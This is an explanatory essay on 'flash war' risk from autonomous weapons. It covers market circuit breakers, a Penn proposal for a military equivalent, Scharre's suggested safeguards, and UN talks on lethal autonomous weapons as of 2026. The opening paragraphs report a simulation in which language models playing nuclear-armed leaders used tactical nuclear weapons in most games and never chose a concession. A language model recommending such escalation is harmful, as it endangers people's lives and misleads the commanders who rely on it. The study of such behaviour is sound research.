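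Simulations do include an opponent that responds. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing each other's choices. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model knew this was an accident.

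Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, or went further, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a move that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

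These results bear on whether replies escalate, and they also fit Horowitz's concern about the fear of losing quickly. GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) adds that Payne ran all the games in English, and asks whether other languages might encourage more restraint.

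Payne's models played national leaders and did not control weapons. They deliberated at length before each move, and a turn had no fixed length in seconds, so the games cannot show what happens when replies come too fast for people to keep up. A direct test of a flash war would need two opponents' automated weapons responding to each other, with a record of how many shots each shot triggered and how long each response took. The Patriot incidents and the Zaporizhzhia strike provide neither number.

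## Circuit breakers in markets and the search for a military equivalent

The CME's software stopped E-mini trading on 6 May because stop-loss orders were about to push the price down too far. Many traders had left these orders, and each batch of sales could lower the price enough to trigger the next. When a price change was about to trigger stop orders, the software checked whether they would move the price beyond a preset range, which was six index points for the E-mini. If so, the exchange stopped matching buyers with sellers.

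For the next five seconds nobody could trade, but everyone could still add, change or withdraw orders. The exchange then reopened with an auction, at the single price that let the most contracts change hands. Suppose buyers want 400 contracts at up to 1,058 and another 600 at up to 1,057, while sellers offer 500 at 1,056 or more and 500 more at 1,057 or more. Only 400 contracts could trade at 1,058 and only 500 at 1,056, but all 1,000 could trade at 1,057, so the market reopens there. In ordinary trading, a large sale can use up the waiting bids before slower buyers react. An auction pools several seconds' worth of bids, which removes most of the advantage of being fast.

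US exchanges also had breakers for the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of October 1987. None triggered on 6 May, as MarketWatch notes. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which was down about 9.2% at its worst. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading, because the rule did not require a halt at that level after 2:30 p.m. According to IEX (2020), a stock exchange, the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better.

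### The rules since 2010

Regulators started with single shares. From June 2010, if the price of a share in the S&P 500 changed by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all US markets. In September, the SEC extended this rule to the Russell 1000, a broader index, and some exchange-traded funds.

These pauses began only after someone had traded at a bad price. In 2012 the SEC approved price bands, which began replacing the pauses in 2013. An exchange may not execute a trade more than a set percentage above or below the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most of the day the limit is 5% for large companies and 10% for most others. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. This rule would have prevented the trades in 2010 in which some people sold $40 shares for one cent.

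The market-wide rule now uses the S&P 500, which IEX considers a better basis than the Dow for coordinating halts in shares and futures. JD Supra lists three thresholds: falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in a day. A 7% or 13% fall stops trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m., and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The SEC made the rule permanent in 2022. Exchanges must take part in industry-wide tests of the system and submit an analysis after any halt.

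On 24 August 2015, safeguards in one part of the market contributed to problems in another. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes how nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading on time on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). The funds were already trading, and without prices for those shares, traders struggled to judge what the funds were worth. Many funds fell steeply, which set off 1,278 halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, an average of more than three each. Late openings cannot explain all of the volatility, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though those shares opened on time.

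The market-wide breaker did better in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. It stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, each time after a 7% fall. In *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, the World Federation of Exchanges reports that, on average, prices steadied and selling pressure eased after the halts. The federation represents exchanges, and four halts are a small sample. A pause can make trading more orderly, but it cannot remove a good reason to sell, and the S&P 500 still closed 9.5% down on 12 March and 12% down on 16 March.

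China's stock market circuit breaker, introduced in January 2016, lasted four trading days. A 5% move in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. Both happened on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who feared being unable to sell had a strong reason to sell immediately, which pushed the index closer to the 7% threshold. The Chinese regulator called this a magnet effect. A circuit breaker on weapons could have the same effect if commanders who expected a forced pause rushed to fire before it began.

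### What would be missing in war

An exchange can see every order and halt trading without anyone's consent, because all orders pass through its computers and it only has to stop matching them. Weapons have no such common system, so no one can see both sides' forces and instructions, and each army would have to stop its own weapons. A missile already in flight would also keep going during a pause, unlike orders waiting in a market, which do nothing.

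An exchange's power to pause trading is not enough if traders can go elsewhere. On the day of the 2010 crash, the NYSE paused trading in individual shares well above the average number of times from about 1:00 p.m., but people could still trade those shares on other exchanges. A market-wide halt now applies to everyone. CTA Plan's *SIP Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Overview* (2020) describes how the NYSE group's exchanges stop trading all securities when they receive a single message. Nobody can stop two armies with such a message. The UN Security Council can demand a ceasefire, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto the demand.

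Traders can all see how far the S&P 500 has fallen, even though they may disagree about what a share is worth. Enemies would disagree about how many drones were attacking, who had sent them and whether a missile had hit a barracks or a school, and they would have reasons to misreport their own actions.

Exchanges can also cancel trades, as they did after the crash, although some firms complained that the process was not transparent. Uncertainty over cancellations had made firms less willing to trade, so in September 2010 the SEC approved more objective standards. Because an exchange can undo the worst trades, it can react a little late. Military strikes can't be undone, so a military circuit breaker would have to react earlier, which would mean more false alarms.

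### The Penn proposal

*Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes a military circuit breaker. Its authors are an army officer, a mathematician who used to work in finance, and a former bond trader who teaches military ethics. They accept that an ordinary circuit breaker would be impractical because war has no central control, so they want international treaties to require a breaker inside every military AI system.

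The military circuit breaker would rely on an "escalation metric" that might combine growth in the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting to new fronts and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too quickly, autonomous weapons and AI decision systems on all sides would pause or scale back offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

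Getting both sides to stop at the same moment would be difficult. If each side's software calculated the metric from its own sensors, one might reach the threshold well before the other. If both relied on a shared signal, jamming could block it. In either case, one side could pause alone. The trading firms that paused their programs in 2010 left sellers with fewer buyers but protected themselves, whereas an army would gain no protection from pausing alone.

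A simple calculation shows how much trust a pause would need. Suppose a side loses 10 if it pauses while its opponent fights on, 4 if both fight on, 1 if it fights on while its opponent pauses, and nothing if both pause. If *p* is the probability that the opponent pauses, the expected losses are

pausing: 10 × (1 − *p*)

fighting on: *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*).

Pausing is better only if *p*, the probability that the opponent also pauses, is above 6/7, or about 86%. If attacking a paused opponent brings a gain of 2 instead of a loss of 1, fighting on is better even when the opponent is certain to pause. Reliable inspections could make the pause work in the first case, but in the second a treaty would also need a penalty for cheating.

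Inspections would be difficult. The Penn paper cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent, but its inspectors can examine factories and watch workers destroy stockpiles. A software limit is much easier to remove after the inspectors leave. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that outsiders can count missile silos but cannot easily verify how a country's software and operations work. A country that revealed enough to prove its compliance might also reveal how to defeat its weapons.

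The paper acknowledges that an aggressor might achieve its aims without reaching the threshold. It suggests metrics that detect subtler aggression, and an exception that lets defenders respond proportionally. But both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, so both could invoke the exception. If "proportional" meant one shot for each shot received, the exchange would continue without growing.

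They say less about an aggressor that *wants* the pause. It could seize a strip of land in an hour and then trigger the circuit breaker, perhaps with decoys, before the defenders could counterattack. Sarao's false orders show that people will manipulate the signals that automated systems respond to. The authors accept the risk of "short-term tactical defeats" to avoid a wider war, but a government would find that hard to do if the defeat meant losing a city.

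The proposal to start with simulations at the Pentagon's AI office is more practical. It needs no treaty, and the simulations could show how often a circuit breaker triggered by a given metric would stop a fight that it shouldn't.

### Limits on one's own weapons

Scharre said that war had no good way to call a timeout, meaning one that would bind both sides. Later in the same interview, he favoured "human circuit breakers" that a military would put on its own systems. Autonomous weapons and cyberweapons would stop after reaching a limit on how much they could do, unless a person acted to let them continue.

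Such a limit needs no cooperation from the enemy, yet it can stop a loop that involves both sides. In the earlier example, each shot draws an average of 1.5 in return, so ten rounds of reply bring the total to about 171 shots. If one side's weapons stop after ten shots, the other side's weapons fire about 15 in reply and then have nothing more to respond to, so the exchange ends after about 25 shots. This works only if the opponent's weapons are firing in response. Against a deliberate attack, the limit would leave its owner exposed until someone lifted it, so a military would have to set it high enough for its forces to survive the first minutes. Such limits are therefore easiest to justify in peacetime and in crises, when an accident is more likely than an all-out attack.

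A military could also decide, without another country's agreement, to require human approval for particular steps, such as firing on a crewed ship or striking the other country's territory. This would do little to slow a fight between two swarms, but it could keep the fight from spreading. The Penn authors doubt that approval would mean much under pressure. They imagine an AI system warning that Chinese paratroopers are heading for Taiwan and offering several responses, with only minutes to choose. A commander with no time to check the system's output might accept its recommendation.

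Scharre suggests ways to make human judgement count for more, though they don't help if the commander has only seconds. Militaries could train an AI system to argue that a warning is a false alarm and point out things to check, such as a training tape left in a computer. They could also copy a rule from nuclear early warning, which calls for two independent ways of detecting a launch, such as satellites and radar. For AI, this might mean a separate program trained on different data.

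### Agreements between rivals

Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, during which some messages had taken hours to get through. A hotline cannot stop the first seconds of fighting, but it can help after an accident by letting one government say that it did not order an attack and is recalling its drones. This works only if the other government answers and believes the message, which may not happen when relations are worst. China cut off several military channels with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan.

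To prevent such accidents, Scharre proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The 1972 agreement set rules for ships and aircraft operating near each other, including a ban on simulating attacks on the other side's ships. Scharre's version would cover how each side's autonomous systems behave and how they signal what they are about to do. The rival militaries would have to cooperate, but they would not need to give up any weapons. Such an agreement could prevent a collision between drone boats, or at least make one easier to recognise as an accident.

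It could also reduce the problem of opposing systems first meeting in a crisis, since each side would know a few things the other's machines should never do. But an opponent could exploit predictable behaviour, for example by surrounding a boat programmed always to keep its distance. Scharre concedes that the rules might not hold in wartime and says they are meant for disputes in which neither side wants a war.

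Scharre wants a binding rule most for nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. Britain and France have made similar statements, and Scharre would like Russia to join. The commitment has no inspections, but he argues that it needs them less than other agreements do, because a government that thinks automating a nuclear launch is a bad idea has no reason to copy a rival that does it. The commitment would not slow a conventional flash war, but it could keep one from automatically becoming a nuclear war. That depends on what human control means in practice, which Scharre says is still very uncertain. A president who has five minutes to decide and relies entirely on an AI system's warning would be in control only in a limited sense.

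### International rules as of December 2026

No treaty specifically limits autonomous weapons, although the general laws of war apply to them. In September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the agreement a first step towards treaty talks. The next step was a November conference in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular kinds of weapon.

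The conference produced much less than most participants wanted. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Lex International, describes how the text weakened overnight. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The countries agreed to develop "an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC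 News, 2026).

Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate one outside the convention, where no single country could block it. Løvold favours this. Such a treaty might discourage the spread of these weapons, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. If the United States and Russia refused, it would do little to prevent a flash war between them.

Scharre considers a complete ban unrealistic because no major military power supports one. He sees more hope for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people rather than objects such as tanks and radars. He points out that soldiers can escape a weapon that targets tanks by climbing out and running away, but they can't escape one that targets people this way. Such a ban might protect many civilians and soldiers trying to surrender, but it would not prevent a flash war, because drones, missiles and ships could still fire on one another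 automatically.
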